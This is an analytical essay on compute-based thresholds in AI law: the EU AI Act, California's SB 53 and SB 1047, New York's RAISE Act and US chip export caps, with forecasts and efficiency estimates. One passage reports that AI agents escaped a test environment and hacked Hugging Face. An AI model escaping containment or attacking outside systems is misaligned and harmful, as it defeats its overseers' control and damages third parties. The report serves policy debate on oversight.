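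10^25 FLOP isn't much by the standards of current hardware. Meta trained that Llama model on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a fairly typical rate, those chips would reach the threshold in about 18 days. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, which the AI company xAI already had in July 2024, would take about three days.

Under a rule of thumb in the July 2025 guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version, with a provider's duties, if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, and the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

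A third of the original compute is a high bar. For Llama 3.1 405B it is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the systemic-risk threshold itself. In 2024 the heaviest fine-tuning that Heim and Koessler knew of took about 14 per cent of the original compute, leaving aside one small robotics model. Fine-tuning is getting closer to a third, since the Chinese company DeepSeek put about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model into later training. Still, a company can change a model's behaviour considerably with much less than a third of the original compute. Another of the six studies looks at changes in behaviour instead, which are closer to what matters but harder to check in advance.

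### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning forecast what would happen if the Commission left the threshold unchanged. They used Epoch AI's database of notable models, which has compute estimates for more than 450 models, and fitted a statistical model to the 296 released between 2017 and 2023. They left out 2024 because the entries looked incomplete.

The researchers first projected the world's total compute for AI. Training compute in the database had grown 6.3-fold a year, while a forecast from the AI 2027 project had total AI compute growing 3.4-fold a year. They gave the lower rate three times the weight of the higher one, a choice they called subjective, and got growth of about 4.1-fold a year. They then assigned 40 per cent of the total to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the following two years.

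Finally, they divide the training compute among models of different sizes. Models no larger than a fraction *m* of the year's largest model get a share *m*^*k* of the compute. In the historical data, *k* was close to 1. If *k* is exactly 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest get 90 per cent of the compute and those in the next tenfold band get 9 per cent. The largest model uses between 5 and 50 per cent of the year's total. A program draws random models in each band until the compute runs out, and repeats this 1,000 times.

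| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 31 (23–39) |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The table gives medians with 90 per cent ranges, and the two middle columns are running totals. The number of models above 10^25 FLOP grows by more each year, but the percentage increase shrinks from nearly 100 per cent in 2025 to 41 per cent in 2028.

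The results depend heavily on the largest model's share of the year's compute. About five average-sized models fit into each tenfold band if that share is half, and about 56 if it is a twentieth. The last column is so steady because the number of models in the top band depends on this share and hardly at all on total compute, and the forecast draws the share from the same distribution every year from 2025 to 2028. The forecast of 14 to 16 models a year is therefore close to an assumption, though not a bad one, since the actual numbers for 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11.

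Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and all 24 observed counts fell within the 90 per cent ranges. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but that seems too strong, because they had fitted the model to data from those same years and four of the 24 counts were zero.

The median for 2028 changes under other reasonable assumptions. It rises from 165 to as much as 359 if smaller models get a larger share of compute than the database suggests, which is plausible because the database leaves out many of them. The median falls to 137 if the largest model's share follows a flatter distribution. The paper prints identical figures for two further variations, apparently a copying error. Erben and colleagues' own forecast, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007 models.

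The number of models above 10^25 FLOP also differs from the number the Act covers. Some of these models are available only in China, and some make images or video and may not count as general-purpose. But the forecast leaves out modified versions and models that companies use only internally. These internal models may also fall under the Act, as Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

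Developers rarely report their training compute, so it is hard to get a firm count of models above the threshold at the end of 2026. The last solid figure is Epoch AI's count of 30 in April 2025, up from 24 at the end of 2024. All six additions came in the last two months of that period. If developers had kept up the pace of those two months, the total would now be about 90. At the slower average pace from the end of 2024 to April 2025, it would be about 65. The median forecast of 77 falls between these, so it looks about right, but an extrapolation from six models is weak evidence.

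### Lowering the threshold or raising it

The Commission faces a dilemma that Heim and Koessler describe. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while better defences, cheaper computing and reassuring experience with existing models can be reasons to raise it. As a rough calculation, suppose that 10^25 FLOP, still the threshold today, was the right figure when the Act came into force, that algorithmic efficiency has since tripled each year, and that the leading training runs have grown 4.5-fold a year. The Commission would by now have had to lower the threshold about 13-fold, to 8 × 10^23 FLOP, to hold it at the same capability, or raise it about 33-fold, to 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, to keep it in the same proportion to the leading run.

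The argument for lowering the threshold is sound with respect to danger, but lowering it soon becomes impractical. Based on the 2024 chip rental prices that Heim and Koessler used, a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP would cost around $200,000 today if computing has kept getting cheaper at the recent rate. Many start-ups and some university groups could afford that. At the end of 2023, Epoch AI's database already had 54 models above 10^23 FLOP, compared with four above 10^25, and it misses many of the smaller ones. Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort and would prefer to address the spread of older capabilities through other rules.

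Some reasons for raising the threshold are better than others. The weakest is that computing has become cheaper, since this brings more companies over the threshold without making any model safer. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that a regulator who raises the threshold for this reason accepts more risk. Arguably the situation is even worse, because having more developers with the same capability makes it more likely that one of them is careless.

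Better defences are a good reason to raise the threshold, but only for the harms they protect against. If software companies use AI to find and fix their own security flaws, a model that is good at hacking becomes less dangerous, but a model that helps somebody make a pathogen is as dangerous as before. Since a single number covers all these harms, the Commission would have to wait until the defences against each of them had improved.

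Experience is probably the best argument for raising the threshold. Regulators chose it as a precaution, because models of that size might be dangerous, so it should go up if they turn out to be harmless. However, this experience comes from older models. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023 may well be harmless, but one trained with the same compute at the end of 2026 should be far more capable, and a higher threshold would exempt both. The Commission could exempt models by age instead. Erben and colleagues mention such a rule but worry that it would complicate the system.

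Their own argument for 10^26 FLOP is mostly about workload. They think a compute threshold is best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that the current one covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. However, raising the threshold once would help only briefly. Kumar and Manning's median forecast has 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, 24 above 10^26 at the end of 2026, and 27 above 10^27 at the end of 2028. To keep the total near 25, the Commission would have to raise the threshold tenfold every two years. If efficiency also triples each year, the effective compute allowed below the threshold would grow 90-fold every two years.

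### How far the first-filter reply goes

One reply to much of this is that the threshold is only a first filter, as Heim and Koessler intend, so some mistakes are acceptable. This works reasonably well for models that the threshold covers unnecessarily, because their developers can rebut the presumption. But besides notification and testing, the EU's threshold brings duties to mitigate risks and secure the model, which Heim and Koessler think should depend on test results. They hoped that the codes of practice, which spell out how companies can comply, would make that distinction.

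Examining a model more closely also takes staff. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The median forecast is that 32 new models will cross the threshold in 2026, about one per staff member. That may be manageable if most are closely related to models the unit already knows, but not if each needs months of testing. By October, the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

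The reply is much weaker for dangerous models below the threshold. Their developers don't have to notify anyone, so the Commission will look more closely at these models only if it finds them itself. It has some means of doing so, since every provider of a general-purpose model must record how much compute it used and hand over the figure on request. The Commission can then designate a model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models. A model that only matches the leading models of two years ago is harder to designate, because the legal test compares it with today's most advanced models.

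## The American 10^26 threshold and the capable models below it

American lawmakers set their threshold ten times higher than the EU's, at 10^26 FLOP, and most combined it with a test of how much a company spends or earns. The higher threshold exempts more small developers, but it also leaves a larger number of capable models uncovered. On 4 December 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

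### How the figure spread

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023. The order required the Commerce Department to define which models companies must report. Until it did, the threshold was 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. No known model had reached 10^26 operations at the time. The department never finished its definition, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then state legislators were already using the 10^26 figure.

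Scott Wiener, a California state senator, used the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, which he introduced in February 2024. The first version applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The second test amounted to a threshold on effective compute, so it would have accounted for better algorithms. It would also have covered more developers every year as the same performance became cheaper to achieve, and critics feared that it would eventually reach start-ups and academics. Wiener dropped it that summer. The final bill applied only to models that used more than 10^26 operations and whose training compute cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing.

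Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold.

SB 53 has two tiers. Anyone who has trained a model above the threshold, or started to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only a "large frontier developer", with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The July 2025 draft let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's bill analysis (2025). Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend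 changes, and changing the numbers in the definition requires a new statute.

That takes time, because California bills usually take effect the following January (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*), and anything faster needs a two-thirds vote or some other special route. A recommendation made in January 2027 would therefore probably not be binding before January 2028. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the new figure would already be out of date by a factor of about three when it took effect.

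New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with the figures from SB 1047. It added coverage of models made by *distillation*, which is training a new model on the outputs of a larger one, if the larger model was above the threshold and the new one cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the law close to California's. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's SB 53, credits that law with inspiring both. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028.

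| Measure | Compute test | Money test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| SB 1047, first version (February 2024) | 10^26, or equal performance in 2024 terms | None | Amended |
| SB 1047, final version | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
| RAISE Act, as first passed (June 2025) | 10^26, or distilled from such a model | Training cost above $100 million, or $5 million if distilled | Amended |
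| SB 53 (September 2025) | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the full duties | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as amended, and Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | In force from January 2027 |

### How tests of cost and revenue age

When a law applies only to models above both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, the stricter condition determines which models it covers. At the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler used, 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million, so the cost test was the stricter one from the start. It gets stricter every year as computing gets cheaper. The table assumes that computing performance per dollar keeps rising at Epoch AI's recent figure of 49 per cent a year, and that algorithmic efficiency triples.

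| Date | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | FLOP that $100 million buys | The same in effective compute (mid-2024 algorithms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| End of 2026 | $26 million | 3.9 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^27 |
| End of 2028 | $12 million | 8.6 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^29 |

If Newsom had signed SB 1047 and nobody had changed its numbers, it would now exempt models trained with up to almost 4 × 10^26 FLOP, or slightly more because the bill adjusted its $100 million cost threshold for inflation. A fixed cost threshold therefore works as a compute threshold that rises by about half each year without any regulator deciding to raise it. That may suit people who mainly want to spare firms with modest budgets. For people worried about what the models can do, it is worse than a fixed 10^26 threshold, because the effective compute allowed below the threshold grows about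 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold.

The American AI laws count every operation equally, whereas the old MTOPS rating for supercomputers took account of the length of the numbers being processed. Nvidia's new Rubin chips do 4.4 times as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, according to Vladimir Nesov, who estimates AI companies' training compute and commented on Anthropic's disclosure in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A company that switches to the shorter format can therefore perform many more operations in the same time on the same machines.

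A revenue test doesn't have these problems. Better algorithms and cheaper chips don't affect the $500 million threshold, and inflation of 3 per cent a year would reduce its real value by only about 14 per cent in five years. But the test responds late, because California uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. Suppose a company's monthly sales start at $23 million in January and grow 10 per cent a month. Its revenue that year is just under $500 million, so it stays outside the "large" tier for the whole of the next year, even though its sales are running at about $2.5 billion annually by the end of it.

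Revenue also measures which developers can afford lawyers and safety staff, and is a weak indicator of which models are dangerous. A company that gives its models away, or a government-backed laboratory, may never reach $500 million. On the other hand, the law includes the revenue of affiliates, so a small AI team inside a large retailer would count as a large developer once it trained a model above 10^26. SB 53 uses compute to determine which models it covers and revenue to determine which developers have the heavier duties.

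### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

The faster algorithmic efficiency improves, the sooner the compute test becomes outdated. The estimate of a threefold gain each year is less certain than its wide use suggests. It comes largely from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, whose data end in 2023. They fitted an equation to more than 200 language model results on standard tests of text prediction, relating a model's loss to its size, its training data and the year. In the equation, progress over the years has the same effect as making the model larger or training it on more text.

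They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The compute needed would fall tenfold in 1.4 years at the fast end of that range and 3.9 years at the slow end, a large difference for a legislature that can change the threshold only once a year.

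In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of the roughly 22,000-fold rise in efficiency that the earlier work implied for 2012 to 2023. When they removed the period's main innovations from small models one at a time, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations reported in the literature added less than another factor of ten, so the total stayed under a hundredfold.

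Most of the missing gain depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The transformer's advantage grew as the training runs got bigger. As an illustration, suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to C^−0.05 for LSTMs and C^−0.06 for transformers, where C is training compute and the exponents are made up. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM then needs C^1.2, which is C^0.2 times as much. Each tenfold increase in C therefore makes the transformer's advantage about 1.6 times larger, with no further invention. Counting such effects, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain at the largest scales, and most of it came from the change from LSTMs to transformers.

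This weakens the case for lowering a threshold by a fixed percentage every year. If much of the progress came from a single design change, then the threefold annual gain is an average of large gains in some years and small ones in others. Small developers may also gain less than the average, so dangerous capability may spread to tiny training runs more slowly than a threefold rate implies. These points offer little reassurance at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, where the runs are large and the scale-dependent gains are biggest.

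Both papers mostly concern the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Since late 2024 companies have also trained "reasoning" models to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by a trend two to three times faster than before, best fitted three of four measures. The fourth showed no acceleration. Epoch AI cautions that several things changed within a few months, including heavier reinforcement learning and more computation during answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* similarly found that the best score on its capability index had risen almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before.

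These capability gains do not measure training efficiency, but they still matter for the threshold because California's total excludes the computation a model uses when it answers.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used capability more directly to measure efficiency. They put many models and benchmarks on one scale, without assuming how ability rises with time or compute, and then estimated how much less compute newer models needed to reach the same point on that scale. Their estimated rate of efficiency improvement was higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

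The most dramatic recent figure is for the cost of running models, not training them. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. The fall was much steeper on a PhD-level science test, where the cost of answering with 75 per cent accuracy dropped from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. These declines combine better algorithms with cheaper chips, smaller models and competition between sellers, so they do not justify lowering a training threshold 13-fold a year. They are relevant to the revenue test, since a company that sells an ageing capability at a thirteenth of last year's price has to sell 13 times as much to keep its revenue level.

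### The Claude models under the threshold

Until recently outsiders had to guess how many capable models fell below 10^26. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has partly answered this for his company. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, summarises his statement that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them far less. He said that the models below the threshold included some that advanced the frontier, and that much of the recent improvement had come from algorithms rather than more compute. He later clarified that the compute figure includes the training that follows the first stage, as the LessWrong user backslashN noted the next day.

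Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. If the compute used in leading training runs had grown 4.5-fold a year from there, it would have reached about 2 × 10^27 FLOP by March 2026. A Claude model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP used less than a twentieth of that amount and less than five times as much as GPT-4, yet it is far more capable than GPT-4. The size of the run can explain very little of that difference.

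Some of Anthropic's models may well be much larger. Nesov notes that "most" need not include the company's strongest line, called Mythos and Fable, and he puts Fable 5 at perhaps 3 × 10^26. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had speculated that Mythos took about 10^27, based on Anthropic's overall supply of chips. The disclosure doesn't rule out either figure, but it showed that outside estimates can be well off. Nesov had guessed that the initial training of one group of Claude models took 3 × 10^26, and now thinks those models were probably below 10^26. Counts and forecasts of models above each threshold rest on the same kind of estimate, so they could be well off too.

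The small totals may also leave out some of the computation that made the models capable. Nesov suspects that one of the smaller Claude models was partly distilled from a larger one. If so, its own training run could have been modest because much of its capability came from the larger model's earlier run. Unlike the EU's rules, SB 53 doesn't mention computation used to generate synthetic training data. New York's original clause on distilled models would have addressed distillation directly.

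SB 53 counts every round of training towards a model's total, so a model can cross 10^26 through a series of modest updates. If a company instead trains a new model from scratch with better algorithms, the count starts at zero, even if the new model is more capable than the one it replaces. Nesov thinks both OpenAI and Anthropic keep training existing models further instead of always starting again.

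SB 53 presumably still covers Anthropic as a company, since "most" implies that at least one model was above the threshold. But the duty to publish a report applies to each frontier model, which excludes models below 10^26. Anthropic publishes reports on those models anyway, but a less careful competitor with equally efficient methods could release a comparable model without reporting anything to the state.

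McCandlish's example of the gap is from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. State officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish blamed the reliance on 10^26.

That is probably only part of the explanation. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a frontier model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model that deceives its developer counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A hack that injured nobody could fail to meet these criteria no matter how much compute the model used, so lowering the threshold alone might have changed nothing.

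Wiener concluded that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. That bill did define incidents more broadly than SB 53, including cases where a model acted on its own in ways no user had asked for, if this clearly raised the risk of critical harm. But it had the same 10^26 test, plus a cost test. If the compute threshold kept the hack out of SB 53, SB 1047 would not have covered it either.

The hack changed OpenAI's position. The company had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on audits, emergency shutdown and incident reporting, and the state published them on 18 November. Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing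 throughout training and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). If the legislature agrees, the compute threshold will matter much less in determining which companies the law covers, though it could still determine how closely the state examines a particular model.

### The dispute over 10^25

When Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, it called 10^26 a starting point. In June 2026 it began recommending 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish said the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. McCandlish considered this reasonable.

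In October, a draft federal bill written by Anthropic began circulating in Congress. The bill treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. It would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). AI safety advocates were among the bill's critics, and said this limit would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to revise the bill, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

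In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that as written "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that the fixed costs of compliance weigh more on small companies than on rich ones such as Anthropic.

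Four days later, McCandlish's disclosure weakened the first half of this argument. The very largest models may well use 10^27, as the long-run trend suggests, but some frontier models used less than a tenth of that. For those models, the proposed threshold is too low by less than a factor of ten, if it is too low at all.

Sacks has a better point about costs. At the prices assumed above, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $2.6 million at the end of 2026 and would cost about $1.2 million two years later. A start-up would reach it by training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens. A hobbyist could not afford that, but a company that has raised $50 million easily could. More companies would reach 10^25 FLOP as prices fall, so Sacks is right to say "eventually".

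Whether the start-ups would have any duties depends on the rest of the law. If the 10^25 threshold applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, it would impose no duties on companies that most people would call start-ups. If California simply replaced 10^26 with 10^25 in SB 53, every company above the new threshold would become a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. A start-up above it would have to publish reports and notify the state of incidents, but would not have the heavier duties. Anthropic's recommendation for large developers is closer to the first arrangement. Sacks and McCandlish could agree on the compute threshold and still disagree about whether the revenue threshold is high enough.

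A lower threshold would soon be outdated too. If efficiency keeps tripling each year, in about two years developers could use less than 10^25 to match the models Anthropic trained with just under 10^26. If efficiency instead grows ninefold each year, they could do so in about one. McCandlish seems to accept this. He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the work on algorithms, and wants regulation to consider actual capabilities and the speed of AI-accelerated research as well as the size of a single run. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published the same day, considers pretraining loss as one such measure.

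The estimate for Fable 5 offers some reassurance about how far the compute needed for a capable model has already fallen. Nesov reasons that if training it took 3 × 10^26 operations, and improvements found in 2026 multiply effective compute by about three, repeating it today would still take about 10^26. On those guesses, Anthropic's strongest released line is close to California's threshold and well above the federal one.

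### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised on *Trust but Verify* and has since joined OpenAI, argued for abandoning model thresholds as the main trigger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, starts from the rise of reasoning models. The size of a training run is a weaker guide to what a model can do once companies can improve the model substantially after the first stage of training, and again by letting it compute for longer when it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a threshold then misses strong models and covers weak ones, and that a legislature trying to fix it will always be behind.

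Ball and Ramakrishnan's other argument would hold even if compute were a perfect measure. Many serious risks depend on what a company does across all its models: how well it guards them against theft, how it uses them internally before release, and whether it notices when one misbehaves. They would therefore regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, much as financial regulators supervise a bank as well as its individual products. The trigger could be yearly spending on AI research and development, for example $1 billion.

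A spending test uses a flow indicator, which better algorithms affect differently from a training total. They let a company train the same model with less compute, but in practice the leading companies spend the savings on more research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that the final training runs of released models took only a small part of it. A single-run threshold leaves out the rest. A spending test would have identified such a company however efficient its final runs were. It would also catch a well-funded company with no sales, which California's revenue test misses.

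McCandlish's disclosure strengthens this argument, since Anthropic is plainly a frontier company but most of its recent models aren't "frontier models" under California law. SB 53's revenue tier already partly reflects this argument, but a company must train a model above 10^26 to be in either tier. The law would not cover a company whose methods were good enough to keep every training run below that figure.

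A proposed California ballot initiative went further towards regulating companies. In January, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) wrote that the initiative would create a state commission to regulate "frontier AI companies", defined as those that do substantial AI research in California and meet certain measures of scale.

Company tests have their own weaknesses. Accountants would have to decide how much of a large technology firm's research budget is for AI, and firms would have reasons to argue for a low figure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group of experts that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, was sceptical of general thresholds based on developer size. It considered training compute the most attractive of the measures based on cost, preferably combined with other measures.

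A compute threshold is attractive partly because it gives small developers certainty. A start-up can work out its training compute in advance and know that it is exempt. If the law depended on capability instead, the start-up might have to pay for tests of its model's biological and hacking skills just to learn that it had no duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test offers similar certainty, since a company knows roughly what it will spend. They argue that it would protect start-ups better than a compute threshold does, because falling prices don't push a small company over a spending threshold.

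The remaining problem is cheap copies of leading models. Some risks, such as help with making a pathogen, come from the model itself, however small the company that trained it. A developer that spends $50 million a year and distils last year's leading model would be exempt under a $1 billion spending test. It would probably also be exempt under a 10^26 threshold. A 10^25 threshold without a revenue test might catch it, along with many harmless start-ups. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach works best if new dangers appear first at the largest companies and society can prepare before other developers catch up.

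## Caps on installed chips and the time to reach a threshold

A company needs chips to train a model, so a government can limit chips instead of models. It then doesn't have to rely on developers to report their training compute, and the United States can also reach companies abroad as long as they need American technology. But even under a cap, owners can do more with the same chips every year because algorithms improve. Since January 2025 the United States has tried a cap on each country's chips, a cap tied to American sales, and a trigger for rented computing.

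### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Exporters would need a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. Companies from 18 close allies, such as Japan and Germany, could buy almost freely at home. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo stayed mostly shut out. The caps applied to everyone in between, including India, Poland and Brazil. (The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced models.)

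Officials measured chips by *total processing performance* (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800. A chip that works twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score.

| Limit | Amount | Roughly, in H100s | Kind of indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country in the middle group | 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 | Stock |
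| Small orders, per buyer | 26.9 million TPP per calendar year | 1,700 | Flow |
| Approved company from outside the embargoed countries, per country | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | Stock, on a schedule |
| Approved company from the US or a close ally | 25 per cent of its chips outside the US and the allied countries, and 7 per cent in any one such country | Depends on the company | Share of a stock |

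The country allocation was a cap on the "cumulative installed base". Chips that broke, were moved elsewhere or went to another buyer no longer counted, as expected of a stock. But officials would have measured the base by adding up the licences they granted after the rule took effect, not by counting the chips present, so chips a country already had would have been left out. One passage had them total the licences by calendar year. If they had started again from zero each January, a country could have received three times its allocation by the end of 2027.

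The allowance for small orders was a flow, and it was separate from the country's allocation because buyers using it didn't need a licence. Ten buyers in one country, each taking the full allowance for three years, would together have received 807 million TPP, slightly more than the whole country's cap. This would have mattered if they all rented their chips to the same developer, but might not have mattered much if they were ten universities.

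Approved companies, which had to accept strict security conditions, also fell outside the country cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Several could operate in one country, each with its own allocation. In 2027, two of them together could have installed the equivalent of 640,000 H100s in a country with a nominal cap of 50,000. The "country cap" therefore limited only the computing power that belonged to owners without approval, not the country's total, which makes sense if the main worry was that chips would be smuggled onward or misused.

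The schedule for these companies comes closest to a frontier-relative threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated how large a cluster a developer would need to train the most advanced models, and set each allocation about 12 months behind. The estimate was reasonable at first, since the allocation for the third quarter of 2025 equals about 80,000 H100s and xAI had a cluster of 100,000 a year earlier. But officials fixed the figures up to three years ahead, so followers would fall more than a year behind if the leaders grew faster than forecast, and could catch up without breaking the rule if the leaders slowed down. The allocation was also flat throughout 2027, so the gap would have widened that year even under the bureau's own approach.

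Limits on shares needed no forecast because they scaled with each company's total. A company with chips equal to a million H100s could put 7% of them, or 70,000, in one middle-group country. If its total grew 2.5-fold, it could put 175,000 there. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential not to "offshore this critical technology", and a limit on shares suits that aim. But it is a poor way to keep a particular capability out of a particular country, because the permitted number of chips keeps rising.

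None of these caps was tested. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Most of the rule was not formally repealed until 19 November 2026, according to law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Before then, GAO had concluded that the press release announcing the decision not to enforce was legally a rule, which the Commerce Department had to submit to Congress.

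### From chips to days

A cap on chips limits operations per second, and a training threshold counts operations in total. A simple formula connects them:

time = FLOP required ÷ (FLOP/s × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it achieves in practice. At full utilisation, a cluster at Executive Order 14110's reporting threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s would perform 10^26 FLOP in 11.6 days. At a more typical 40 per cent, it would take about 29 days.

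If algorithmic efficiency triples, the same capability takes 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the same cluster reaches it in about 10 days with no added chips. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency grows 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold per year, so after one year the cluster would take 16 days at the low end of that range and 5 or 6 days at the high end.

Dividing TPP by 16 gives the speed to use in the formula, in trillions of operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. The table applies this to the Diffusion Rule, assuming 40 per cent utilisation and efficiency that triples each year.

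| Chips | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP | Time for the same capability two years later |
|---|---|---|
| One small buyer's allowance for a year | 4.7 years | 6 months |
| A country's allocation | 59 days | 6.5 days |
| An approved company's allocation, early 2025 | 73 days | 8 days |
| Executive order's cluster threshold | 29 days | 3 days |
| An approved company's allocation, 2027 | 9 days | 1 day |

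Because the approved company's allocation also rises, the two effects multiply. A company using its full allocation would have needed 73 days in early 2025 to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. Two years later, it could have trained an equally capable model in about a day.

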